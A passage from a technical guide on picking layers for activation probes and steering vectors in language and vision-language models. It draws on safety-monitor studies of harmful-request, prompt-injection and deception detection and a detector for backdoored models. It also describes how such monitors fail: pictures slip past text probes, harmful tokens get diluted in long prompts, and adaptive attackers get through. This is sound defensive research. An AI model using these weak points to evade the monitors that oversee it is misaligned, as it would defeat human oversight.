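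The depth of the meeting point varies. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) used the same difference to choose a layer for detecting harmful prompts. The difference peaked at layer 22 of 28 for pictures in Molmo-7B (0.79 of the depth) and at layer 21 of 32 for speech in LLaMA-Omni 8B (0.66), both past the middle. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that similarity between pictures and matching text kept rising with depth, but they didn't subtract the similarity of mismatched pairs, so the rise could simply be due to all activations becoming more alike.

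A large difference shows that pictures and captions match in content, but not that harm is easy to detect. Verma and colleagues checked their choice of layer only for text in many languages. In Llama-3.3-70B, the chosen layer, 57, gave 73% accuracy, compared with 64% at layer 10, 68% at layer 75 and 59% at the last layer. Comparing only three alternatives shows that the rule avoids bad layers, but not that it finds the best one. Their detectors for pictures and speech worked well on most benchmarks, but those detectors were trained on pictures and synthetic speech, so the results don't show that a probe trained on text would transfer.

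### Why a text probe may fail on pictures

The hub test is relative, but a probe's threshold depends on absolute scores. Suppose a probe trained on text gives harmful requests a score of 3 and harmless ones a score of 1, so its threshold is set at 2. If picture inputs all score 2 points lower, harmful ones get 1 and harmless ones get −1. The probe still ranks every harmful picture above every harmless one, for an AUROC of 1, but it flags none of them because they all fall below the threshold. A few labelled pictures would be enough to reset the threshold. If the AUROC on pictures is near 0.5, no threshold will help, and the probe needs new training data or another layer.

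Several findings suggest that shifts of this kind, or worse, are common. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave models harmful pictures and captions describing them. Qwen-VL-Chat refused 87% of the captions about guns and 6% of the pictures. They then looked for the layers where words like "sorry" first gained the most probability when the input was text. At those layers, the activations for pictures were poorly aligned with the activations for their captions. This is compatible with the hub hypothesis, because a picture can be closer to its own caption than to any other caption and still be far from all of them.

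Xiao and colleagues took the average activation for harmful text that the model refused, and subtracted the average for risky picture-and-text inputs that it answered. Adding this difference to the activations for the risky picture-and-text inputs made the model more likely to refuse them. The effect was much larger on risky inputs than on harmless ones at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma-3-12B, just before the layers that control refusal most strongly.

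This result suggests that safety probes don't transfer from text to images. The vector is, by construction, what the harmful text had and the risky pictures lacked, so a probe that relied on this direction would give those pictures low scores. The experiment shows that the later layers respond to the signal when someone supplies it, which is useful for steering but not for monitoring.

Representing harm in images may also take more directions than representing harm in text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that, across ten models, text safety was concentrated in about 5 directions, while visual safety needed at least 50. If so, a single direction learned from text would capture only a small part of visual safety.

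The direct way to test whether a text probe works on pictures is to train it on text, apply it unchanged to pictures at the same layer, and repeat this at every layer. Wang and colleagues did this with emotions in their work on reading and steering, but none of the safety studies above reports this test for harm. Until somebody runs it on the model in question, it is safer to assume that a text probe doesn't work on pictures.

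### A search order

The right starting point depends on which part of the input carries the concept. For most monitors, this order avoids wasted work:

1. Sweep the language model's layers at the last token of the prompt, where the picture and the question can both have an effect. Use examples in which the same question is harmless with one picture and harmful with another, and the reverse.
2. If that fails, or if the concept is in the picture alone, sweep the image tokens. Include the connector's output as layer 0. Try both the average and the maximum over tokens, because a small object may occupy only a few of the 576.
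3. Sweep the encoder, including its last layer. Note which layer the connector takes its input from, since anything that appears only in later encoder layers never reaches the language model.
4. Train one classifier on the encoder's output alone and another on the text alone. If either matches the best probe, the dataset doesn't test whether the model combines the two.

Reports of relative depth should always include the name of the stack, because a depth of 0.5 in the encoder is unrelated to a depth of 0.5 in the language model.

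Some patterns suggest that the search covered the wrong stack, the wrong token or the wrong kind of input.

| Result | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on image tokens is high and flat from layer 0 of the language model | The encoder had already worked out the concept, or the pictures differ in style | Sweep the encoder, and test on pictures from another source |
| The encoder's probe works, but the probe on the connector's output doesn't | The connector lost the information or made it hard to read | Read from the encoder, but don't assume that the language model can act on it |
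| Image tokens show the concept, but the last prompt token doesn't | The model hasn't passed the information on | Monitor the image tokens, and expect the answer to ignore it |
| Probes on the encoder and image tokens are at chance when harm depends on the question | Neither has access to the question | Move to a text token after the picture |
| A text probe ranks pictures correctly but never raises an alarm | Pictures shift all the scores | Reset the threshold with labelled pictures |

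## Choosing the layers for a monitor

A layer sweep often ends with a range of layers that score about equally well. Whoever is building the monitor then has to decide whether to read one of them or many at once, and the better choice depends heavily on the number of labelled examples. They also have to choose which tokens to read. These two choices are easy to confuse because the best-known designs differ in both.

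### One layer or all of them

The simplest monitor is a linear probe on one layer at the last token of the prompt, as in Wu and Wei's layer sweep. On Qwen2.5-7B, this probe has 3,584 weights. The last token is part of the template that opens the assistant's reply, not part of the user's message. The probe gives only one score, before the model has written anything.

The all-layer streaming probe comes from Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that joins the activations of several layers into one long vector and scores every token t. With a set of weights wₗ for each layer l, the score from all L layers is

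s_t = w₁·h₁,t + w₂·h₂,t + … + w_L·h_L,t + b

Wu and Wei's version first divides each layer's activations by their root mean square, which keeps the layers on a similar scale. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe has 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 weights. Nobody has to pick a layer, because training determines how much weight each layer gets.

Scoring every token creates thousands of chances for a false alarm in a long conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a sliding window of M tokens during training:

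s̄_t = (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−M+1}) / M

Suppose M is 16 and the alarm threshold is 0. One token that scores 8 among fifteen that score −2 gives an average of −1.4, which doesn't raise an alarm, but sixteen tokens that score 1 each do. The training loss also gives the most weight to the tokens that matter most for the label, so the probe can score the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless.

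In the full system, this probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a language model on all traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found a single one that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of its success comes from reading many layers.

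### How many labels the all-layer probe needs

Wu and Wei compared the last-token and all-layer probes on the truth dataset, using the same test examples. With few labels, the last-token probe did better at every size of Qwen2.5. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher. The all-layer probe first did better at 10,000 labels on the 14B, 32B and 72B models, and at about 31,600 labels on the four smaller models.

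After that, the benefit depends on model size. With a million labels, the all-layer probe led by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. A team monitoring a large model therefore gains almost no accuracy from the extra layers on this task, however many labels it has.

The all-layer probe also reads every token, so its advantage may not come from the extra layers. Wu and Wei tested the effect of reading more tokens separately, by keeping to one layer and letting the probe learn how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. With 100 labels, this did worse than reading only the last token. With 10,000 labels, it lowered the error by 0.046 on the 1.5B model, 0.040 on the 7B and 0.025 on the 32B.

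With 10,000 labels, the all-layer probe still performed worse than the last-token probe on the 1.5B and 7B models. The single-layer probe with learned token weights was therefore probably the best of the three designs in that setting, though Wu and Wei scored it on a smaller test set. For a team with around 10,000 labels, reading more tokens looks like a better first step than reading more layers.

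A more complicated probe on the same layer is unlikely to help with this task. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network lowered AUROC by an average of 0.001 across 13 models.

### Working out the error in advance

The label law from the section on model size predicts the all-layer probe's error on truth for N billion parameters and D labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,400

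The fraction B / (B + D√N) is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor E(N) that remains. It equals one half when D = B/√N, so a model with four times as many parameters needs half as many labels to close half the gap.

Take a model with 7.6 billion parameters and 10,000 labels:

- The floor is 0.15 × 7.6^(−0.22) ≈ 0.096.
- √7.6 is about 2.76, so D√N is about 27,600.
- The share left to cover is 3,400 / (3,400 + 27,600) ≈ 0.11.
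- The predicted error is 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11 ≈ 0.14.

With 100,000 labels, the share left falls to 0.012 and the prediction to 0.10. With a million labels, the prediction is barely lower, because the probe has already almost reached the floor.

The formula underestimates the error for Qwen2.5-7B. The model's measured error fell to 0.15 only at about 16,000 labels, so at 10,000 it was still between 0.15 and 0.20. The formula uses one constant B for all seven sizes, and the 7B model needs more labels than that constant implies. With a separate fit, the 7B model's error gets halfway to its floor at about 2,100 labels instead of 1,200.

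The constant also has to be refitted for every concept, and concepts vary widely. The table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needed on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Labels for an error of 0.15 | Labels for an error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | 330 | 920 |
| Sycophancy | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Prompt injection | 1,600 | 8,200 |
| Policy violation | 11,000 | 220,000 |
| Truth | 16,000 | Not reached with a million |
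| Jailbreak | 61,000 | Not reached with a million |

The law for base models overestimated the last-token probe's error on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 in all 56 combinations of model size and label count, by 0.084 on average. Wu and Wei didn't run the all-layer probe on assistants, so the crossing point of 10,000 labels may not hold for them.

### More labels or a better layer?

The last-token probe allows a fair comparison, because Wu and Wei measured the effects of both its layer and its labels. Its error falls more gradually as labels accumulate, so they raise both terms of the fraction to a power g:

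share left to cover = B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g), with B = 304 and g = 0.61

For the 7B model, this gives 6.0% of the distance at 10,000 labels and 1.5% at 100,000. The distance is less than 0.5, so the extra 90,000 labels can lower the error by at most 0.5 × 0.045, or about 0.022. Reading the best layer instead of the last one lowered the error by 0.049.

On both the smallest and largest models in the family, choosing a better layer gained more than ten times the labels would. On the 0.5B model, the better layer gained 0.084, while ten times the labels would gain at most 0.047. On the 72B model, the figures are 0.018 and 0.012. The formula is typically off by 0.025 from the measurements, so the ratios are rough, but a layer sweep takes only a few hours of computation, and 90,000 labels would cost far more.

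For a team with only 1,000 labels, increasing to 10,000 on the 7B model could lower the error by up to 0.073, more than the choice of layer did. The gain from choosing a better layer is also measured against the last layer, so a team that already reads at 70% of depth has most of that gain, and a finer sweep will add little.

The source of the labelled data can matter more than either. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained one probe only on conversations from their automated attack generator and another on a mixture that included real deployment data. Each training set had a little over 300,000 labelled passages. They scored the probes by the area under the curve up to a 10% false-alarm rate, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mixture raised the score from 0.698 to 0.836 on conversations from outside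 the generator and lowered it by only 0.007 on new conversations from the generator.

A probe's performance also depends on whether its training labels cover single passages or whole conversations. Alfano and colleagues compared the two kinds of label with the layer fixed. In one matched pair of probes, the score for picking out harmful requests was 0.900 with passage labels and 0.641 with conversation labels, a gap that trying other layers would not have closed. Conversation labels did slightly better for judging whole conversations, at 0.958 against 0.947.

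### The layers that working monitors read

Most published monitors read a single layer, usually a middle one. In 2024, Anthropic built a detector for models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The detector used a direction computed as the difference between middle-layer activations after a "yes" and after a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. This direction almost perfectly separated prompts that set off the bad behaviour from those that didn't. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues later found that linear probes on intermediate activations could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

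In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) read their deception probe at about layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a relative depth of 0.28. Wu and Wei's best layer for truth in Qwen2.5-72B was layer 64 of 80. Deception and falsehood are related concepts, yet these layers are about half the network apart. The models, training examples and tokens probed all differ, so the gap is little evidence of where models represent deception, but it is a good reason not to copy a layer number from another monitor.

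Google's monitor for hacking requests also reads one layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a fixed layer from the middle of the model and focused on how to combine the tokens. Their main problem was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and training on long prompts to get similar results cost more than ten times as much.

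It is easy to see why an average over tokens fails. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99, and the harmful part disappears. An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise:

score = Σ exp(q·y_t) (v·y_t) / Σ exp(q·y_t)

Here y_t is the activation at token t after a small neural network has transformed it, q determines how much each token counts, and v·y_t measures the concept at that token. This probe raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues did better with a version that keeps only the highest v·y_t, which is 5 in the example. They also tried the highest average over windows of ten tokens.

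The best probes were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain lowered the error further, though the margins of error are wide. None of these designs did much to stop attackers who adapted to the monitor. All the probes used the same layer, so the results don't show whether another layer would have worked better on long prompts.

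Alfano and colleagues compared only three layers for their monitor, which runs on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The monitor uses a small recurrent network that carries a summary from one token to the next. They searched 648 configurations across six probe designs, in which each probe read the input to block 23, 26 or 30 (counting from zero). Block 26 worked best for three of the designs, including the final monitor, and block 30 worked best for the other three.

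The search varied the learning rate, the smoothing and other settings at the same time, so it doesn't establish that different probe designs need different layers. Block 30 was also the deepest one tried, so the best layer for those three designs may be deeper. The obvious next step is to extend the search past block 30.

With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the monitor detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a large language model reading the text. When the monitored model served 64 users at once, the monitor reduced its output speed by 4.8% if the two shared a GPU and by 0.6% if the monitor had its own. A version that read every layer would have to move many times as much data for each token, which is a practical reason to use one layer even when accuracy is the same.

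### New applications can change the best layer

All these choices depend on test data, and *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how that data can make every layer look good. The paper studied agents that read emails, files and web pages, some of which contained instructions planted by an attacker. The usual test compares the moment just after the agent reads planted text with other moments in the same attacked conversations. A classifier that used only seven numbers about the conversation, such as how many messages it had and how long they were, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model.

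They therefore added harder comparisons. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the planted text. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but a harmless message, such as a note that a meeting has moved to Friday. At the default threshold, the ordinary probe flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes in applications it had trained on. Adding such examples to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%.

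Choosing the layer was harder because scores on held-out data from the training applications were close to 1.0 at most layers. Kale and Vishwanath took all layers within 0.005 of the best score and picked the one nearest the middle. They then trained on two applications, such as banking and Slack, and tested on two others, such as travel and office work. The table gives the AUROC for telling an attack from its clean twin in the new applications.

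| Model | AUROC at the chosen layer | Shortfall from the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | None |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.98 | None |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.96 | None |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The middle layer was the best choice for three models, the same three where detection carried over well to new applications. For the other three, a better layer would have closed about half of the gap. The earliest layers did worst in new applications, possibly because they mostly carry wording specific to the old ones. But in Qwen3.5-9B the best layers were fairly early, so always choosing the middle layer would make detection worse for some models.

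The shortfalls are probably a little too large, because they are measured against the layer that scored best on the test data itself. The 95% interval for Qwen3.5-9B's 0.84 is wide, from 0.78 to 0.90, because there are so few distinct tasks.

A deeper problem with the measure is that differences between layers could also partly reflect how well they preserve vocabulary. A classifier that used only word counts from the latest document distinguished attacks from their clean twins in new applications with an AUROC of 0.99, better than most of the probes, so the benchmark's attacks evidently have recognisable wording. When the attacker's request appeared as plain text, the word-count classifier scored 0.78 and the improved probe 0.85. Results by layer for those attacks would be a better guide for a real monitor.

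The choice of threshold caused more problems than the choice of layer. In new applications, the improved probe gave lower scores overall, and at the default threshold it flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the ordinary probe. The ordinary probe caught more partly because it flagged nearly everything, including 94% of the look-alikes.

An all-layer probe avoids the choice of layer, but training may still give weight to any layer that separates the training examples, including early ones whose signals don't carry over. Kale and Vishwanath tested only single-layer probes, so this possibility still needs to be checked.

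### A checklist for a new model version

A new version needs a new probe in any case, and sweeping every layer while training it adds little work.

1. Confirm which token and layer the software returns. A changed chat template can move the last token of the prompt, and layer numbering can differ between libraries.
2. Train a new probe at every layer, from the embedding to the last, using the old labels. Include the layer at the old monitor's relative depth as a reference. If the monitor reads all layers, retrain it too and compare it with the best single layer.
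3. Run the word-count baseline on the same examples, adding simple facts such as length and position. If it matches the probes, fix the data before comparing layers.
4. List the layers on the plateau, for example with the 0.5-point rule, and choose among them using unfamiliar data. Repeat the training with several random seeds, since Kramár and colleagues found large differences between seeds, especially for nonlinear probes.
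5. Set a new threshold even if the layer stays the same.

The unfamiliar data should contain several kinds of example, because each can expose a different fault.

| Held-out examples | Fault they can expose |
|---|---|
| Harmful cases from a product or topic absent from training | The layer carries mostly familiar wording |
| Clean twins | The probe reacts to the moment in the conversation |
| Harmless look-alikes | The probe reacts to formatting or alarming words |
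| Conversations much longer than those in training | The signal gets diluted, or false alarms pile up |
| Ordinary traffic from each product | The threshold doesn't carry over |

The last row matters because a monitor's false-positive rate can vary widely between kinds of traffic. With one fixed threshold, Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless deployment conversations and 19% of harmless conversations from a company that specialises in attacks.

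A different layer should replace the old one only if it catches more harmful cases at the false-alarm rate the monitor will use, and by more than chance would explain. AUROC alone isn't enough, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would deploy. Suppose that, with both layers set to flag 1% of ordinary traffic, the old one catches 360 of 400 unfamiliar attacks and the candidate catches 376. The comparison depends on the attacks that only one layer caught. Suppose the old layer alone caught 8 and the candidate alone caught 24. Equally good layers would split those 32 attacks about 16 to 16, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A count of 24 is almost three standard deviations above that, which is a good reason to switch. A split of 13 to 19 would not be a good reason, because chance could easily produce it.

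This calculation is valid only if the candidate layer was chosen on other data, so it is best to choose the candidate using half of the unfamiliar examples and compare it with the old layer on the other half.

Two other results are reasons to search more layers. The first is that the best layer is at the edge of the range searched, as block 30 was in Beam. The second is that a larger model's probe does worse than the probe on its predecessor from the same family, trained with the same labels, since Wu and Wei found that error usually falls with size. If every layer does badly on the look-alikes, moving the probe won't help, and the training data needs more look-alikes instead.

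## Choosing the layer for steering

Probe scores don't show whether the later layers would respond to a change, so the steering layer needs a search of its own.

### Building and adding the vector

The usual steering vector is the same difference of means that the simplest probes use, computed at the chosen layer:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Then, while the model processes a new text, replace that layer's output h with

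h′ = h + αv

and let the remaining layers run as usual. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. With α = 1, the average activation without the concept lands exactly on the average activation with it.

Activations tend to grow with depth, so a steering vector of fixed length is smaller relative to the activations in later layers. Wang and colleagues therefore scale the steering vector v to length 1 and add α‖h‖v to the activation h. With α = 0.12, the added vector is always 12% as long as the activation. They also repeat each test with a random vector, because a large enough vector in any direction changes the output.

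A trained probe's weights usually make a worse steering vector than the difference of means. Suppose the means for cheerful and neutral texts differ by 3 in one dimension and by 1 in another, and the variance within each group is 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance in that dimension, which gives (1/3, 1). Adding that vector mostly changes the second dimension, although the groups differ mainly in the first.

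Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from the best probe direction to the difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They set the steering strength for each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, they were about equally effective. A team that already has a trained probe should therefore compute a separate vector for steering.

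### Too early and too late

Steering failed near both ends of the invented ten-layer model. It can fail in real models for similar reasons, but the boundary between layers where it works and layers where it fails is less sharp.

A change made at an early layer passes through many later layers, which can cancel it or spread it into unrelated computations. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how much small random pushes at different layers changed the output of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. On arithmetic prompts, the output changed by 1,038 units per unit of push at layer 18 and by 415 at layer 24. On all five kinds of prompt, steering tended to work worse at layers where random pushes had more effect, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.99. Part of this pattern may come from differences in activation size, since a push of one unit disturbs a longer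 vector proportionally less.

Later layers also amplify some directions far more than others. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used the second derivatives of the model's loss with respect to the steering vector to find the most sensitive directions. The part of the vector along these directions typically made up only 1 to 5% of its squared length. Steering with this part alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. The low end is close to chance, but for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 100% at all three layers tested. Subtracting this part from the full vector improved the generated text in all 25 comparisons.

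The same study gives no simple reason to prefer late layers, because the unevenness between directions didn't rise or fall consistently with depth. On three of the four tasks, the ordinary difference-of-means vector pushed behaviour the wrong way at most layers. A sweep that recorded only the size of the change, and not its sign, could pick one of those layers.

At the other end of the network, few layers remain to act on the change. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to track when the name of an emotion became a likely next word. Its typical rank was in the tens of thousands up to layer 22, then jumped to first or second at layer 23. Steering, which worked best a few layers earlier, had almost no effect in the last three. They propose that steering works once the concept has formed but before the model has settled on its words, and they turn this into a formula:

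steering effect at layer l ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The formula predicted the best steering layer exactly in Qwen, but missed by one layer in Phi-4-Multimodal and by nine in MiniCPM-o-4.5. This is weak support for the formula, because θ and τ were chosen separately for each model, leaving two adjustable numbers to match a single layer. The idea behind the formula is still plausible, but it isn't reliable enough to choose a layer without a sweep.

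### A peak for steering, a plateau for reading

Wang and colleagues found the best steering layers of the three models in a much narrower range than the best reading layers.

| Model | Layers | Best for reading (relative depth) | Best for steering (relative depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

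They call the steering range an architectural invariant and recommend it for other models. Three models are too few to support that, since three layers picked at random would fall within a range this narrow about one time in six. MiniCPM's best steering layer may also be due to chance, because steering barely worked in that model. Adding the joy vector at four of its layers at once raised the joy score by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.55 in Qwen and 0.42 in Phi-4.

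The paper's headline figure is that steering at the right four layers is 26 times as effective as steering at the single best reading layer. But between single layers (18 and 27 in Qwen), the ratio is about 7.

The reading layers may be widely scattered largely because many layers are nearly tied. Sadeghi and Becker measured probing and steering at ten depths. From three eighths of the depth upward, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any one model and concept. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The steering columns give the change in the model's preference for true answers over false ones, and for positive words over negative ones.

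| Relative depth | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.886 | −0.02 | 0.915 | 0.07 |
| 0.31 | 0.946 | 0.46 | 0.971 | 0.30 |
| 0.44 | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.959 | 0.19 | 0.977 | 1.11 |
| 0.63 | 0.948 | 0.07 | 0.970 | 1.10 |
| 0.88 | 0.937 | 0.01 | 0.964 | 1.14 |

When AUROC varies as little across layers as it does in the AUROC columns, small differences between test sets could put the best reading layer almost anywhere in the upper part of the network. That could explain the depths of 0.81 and 1.00 in the first table. MiniCPM's depth of 0.29 is just below the plateau, where Sadeghi and Becker's probes scored 0.01 to 0.04 below their best on these two concepts. Wang and colleagues had only 375 examples, so a difference of that size could easily be noise. This evidence is indirect because the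 two studies used different models and concepts.

The steering curve for truthfulness, by contrast, has a clear peak. Between the best depth and a depth of 0.88, AUROC fell by about 0.02 in each of the three models, while the steering effect shrank by a factor of 4 in Qwen, 17 in Gemma and 41 in Llama. These results support a modified version of the claim that the best reading layer is not the best steering layer, in which many layers are about equally good for reading but only some of them are useful for steering.

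The recommended range of 0.48 to 0.74 is less well supported. Truthfulness steering worked best at 0.31 in Llama and 0.44 in the other two models. Sentiment steering worked best at 0.50 in Gemma, but at 0.88, the deepest layer tested, in Llama and Qwen. Much of this difference is probably due to how Sadeghi and Becker measured the two effects. For sentiment, they looked only at the next word after a phrase like "Overall, the experience was", and steering at a late layer can make "great" more likely without further computation. For truthfulness, they compared the probabilities of whole answers.

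### Predicting the layer with the logit lens

A steering sweep is slower than a probe sweep because it has to rerun the model for every layer and strength. Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile is an attempt to predict the result from ordinary, unsteered runs. It uses prompts with a one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". The main score is

A(l) = share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer l ranks the correct word first

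If the lens gets 60 of 200 prompts right at layer 22, then A(22) is 0.30. The profile also includes the sensitivity to random pushes described above and the extra accuracy gained when a small trained network corrects the activations first. That extra accuracy shows whether the answer is present in a form the lens misses.

The reason this might predict steering is simple if one ignores the later layers and the final normalisation. Let w be the target word's row in the unembedding. Adding αv to the stream changes the word's score from w·h to

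w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

so steering works when v points towards the word. If the lens can already find the right words at a layer, the average activations for two different answers probably differ along the directions of those words.

Billa tested 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, in five models. Concepts with a higher peak score were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. These correlations are somewhat inflated because many concepts scored near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

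Choosing a layer means comparing layers for the same concept. In this comparison, the correlations between the score and the steering effect ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. Some of this agreement arises because both rise with depth. In Gemma-2-2B, the pooled correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after Billa controlled for the layer number.

The profile was most useful where steering at the middle layer, a common default, failed. Billa tried to make two models answer "Paris" where they would normally answer "London". In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 13 of 26 left the example completions unchanged, but with steering at layer 22, the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B, steering at layer 8 of 16 had no effect, but steering at layer 13 worked. The lens score was zero at both middle layers.

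Probes would not have helped choose the steering layer in Gemma-2-2B. Logistic probes classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the best probe raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best steering layer.

An even simpler rule, always steering Gemma-2-2B at its second-to-last layer, did nearly as well as the profile. It gave the same result on three of the five tasks, and 92% and 79% of the profile's effect on the other two. The last layer needs to be left out of the search because, on geography questions, it had the highest lens score but steering there had almost no effect.

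All of these tasks require a single-word answer, so they favour layers close to the output. A late layer would have been a poor choice for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's models. In Billa's own test of refusal in Llama-3.2-1B, steering also worked from the middle layer onwards. The profile is a reasonable shortcut for making a particular word more likely, but there is little evidence yet that it can identify the right layer for changing a broader behaviour such as deception.

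### Separate searches for three safety behaviours

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) searched separately for layers to read from and layers to steer in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They studied deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and whether a conversation has high stakes.

For reading, they trained a difference-of-means probe at every layer and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. For steering, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. Let D be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The effect of steering the transcript's activations is then

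effect = (D steered − D without behaviour) / (D with behaviour − D without behaviour)

Suppose D averages −0.6 for honest transcripts and 0.4 for deceptive ones, and steering raises the honest average to −0.1. The effect is 0.5, half the original distance between the two averages. They measured this effect at every layer with α = 1 and chose the five neighbouring layers with the highest total effect.

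| Behaviour | Reading layer | AUROC there | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

For high stakes and sycophancy, the steering layers end nine or ten layers before the reading layer. For deception, the reading layer, layer 12, is also one of the steering layers. This overlap is weak evidence of a real exception, because AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and layer 12 scored only slightly higher than the rest.

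They then steered on new kinds of data and measured the effect on the model's yes-or-no judgement and on its written answers, which another language model rated from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The two measures often gave different results. On real conversations, steering towards high stakes at α = 2 had an effect of 1.34 on the judgement, more than the distance between the classes, but the rating of the written answers rose only from 1.7 to 2.4. For deception, the ratings moved by at most 1.4 points.

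Sycophancy gave the strangest result. Steering at α = 1 made the model less likely to judge arithmetic conversations as sycophantic, with an effect of −0.92, but raised the sycophancy rating of its own answers from about 1 to 9.4. Coherence fell to 4.2 out of 10, so some of those answers were probably incoherent as well as sycophantic. Each rating is an average over only 24 answers, and nobody compared the ratings with human ones.

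A search for the best layer probably has to measure the outcome one cares about. Bajwa and Poesio chose layers 6 to 10 by their effect on the model's judgement, and these may not be the best layers for changing what it writes. Testing the effect on writing would mean rating 768 answers per steering strength (24 at each of 32 layers), which is practical for a model of this size. They also searched only for layers that induce a behaviour. Most safety uses need to suppress one, and the best layers for that could be different.

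### How far one layer can serve

Even within one model, the best steering layer depends on the behaviour and on how researchers measure it. These results all come from the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B.

| What steering was meant to change | Measured by | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived high stakes or sycophancy | Judgement of a transcript | 6–10 |
| Truthfulness | Preference among whole answers | 10–12 |
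| Perceived deception | Judgement of a transcript | 11–15 |
| Sentiment | Choice of the next word | 16–28, about equal |

The best layer may also differ between inputs. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) steered Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on multiple-choice questions about 13 behaviours. For each question, they measured how steeply the preference for the target answer rose with the steering strength α. The best layer for an individual question was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen. Using each question's own best layer would have raised the average slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

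Those gains are an upper limit, because they require knowing the best layer in advance. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the prompt, which raised the slope by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. The share of questions that steering moved in the right direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen. Because these improvements were on new questions, they show that some of the variation in the best layer is predictable. They are probably too small for most teams to justify running a second model before every answer, but the method may be worth trying where a fixed layer steers many inputs in the wrong direction.

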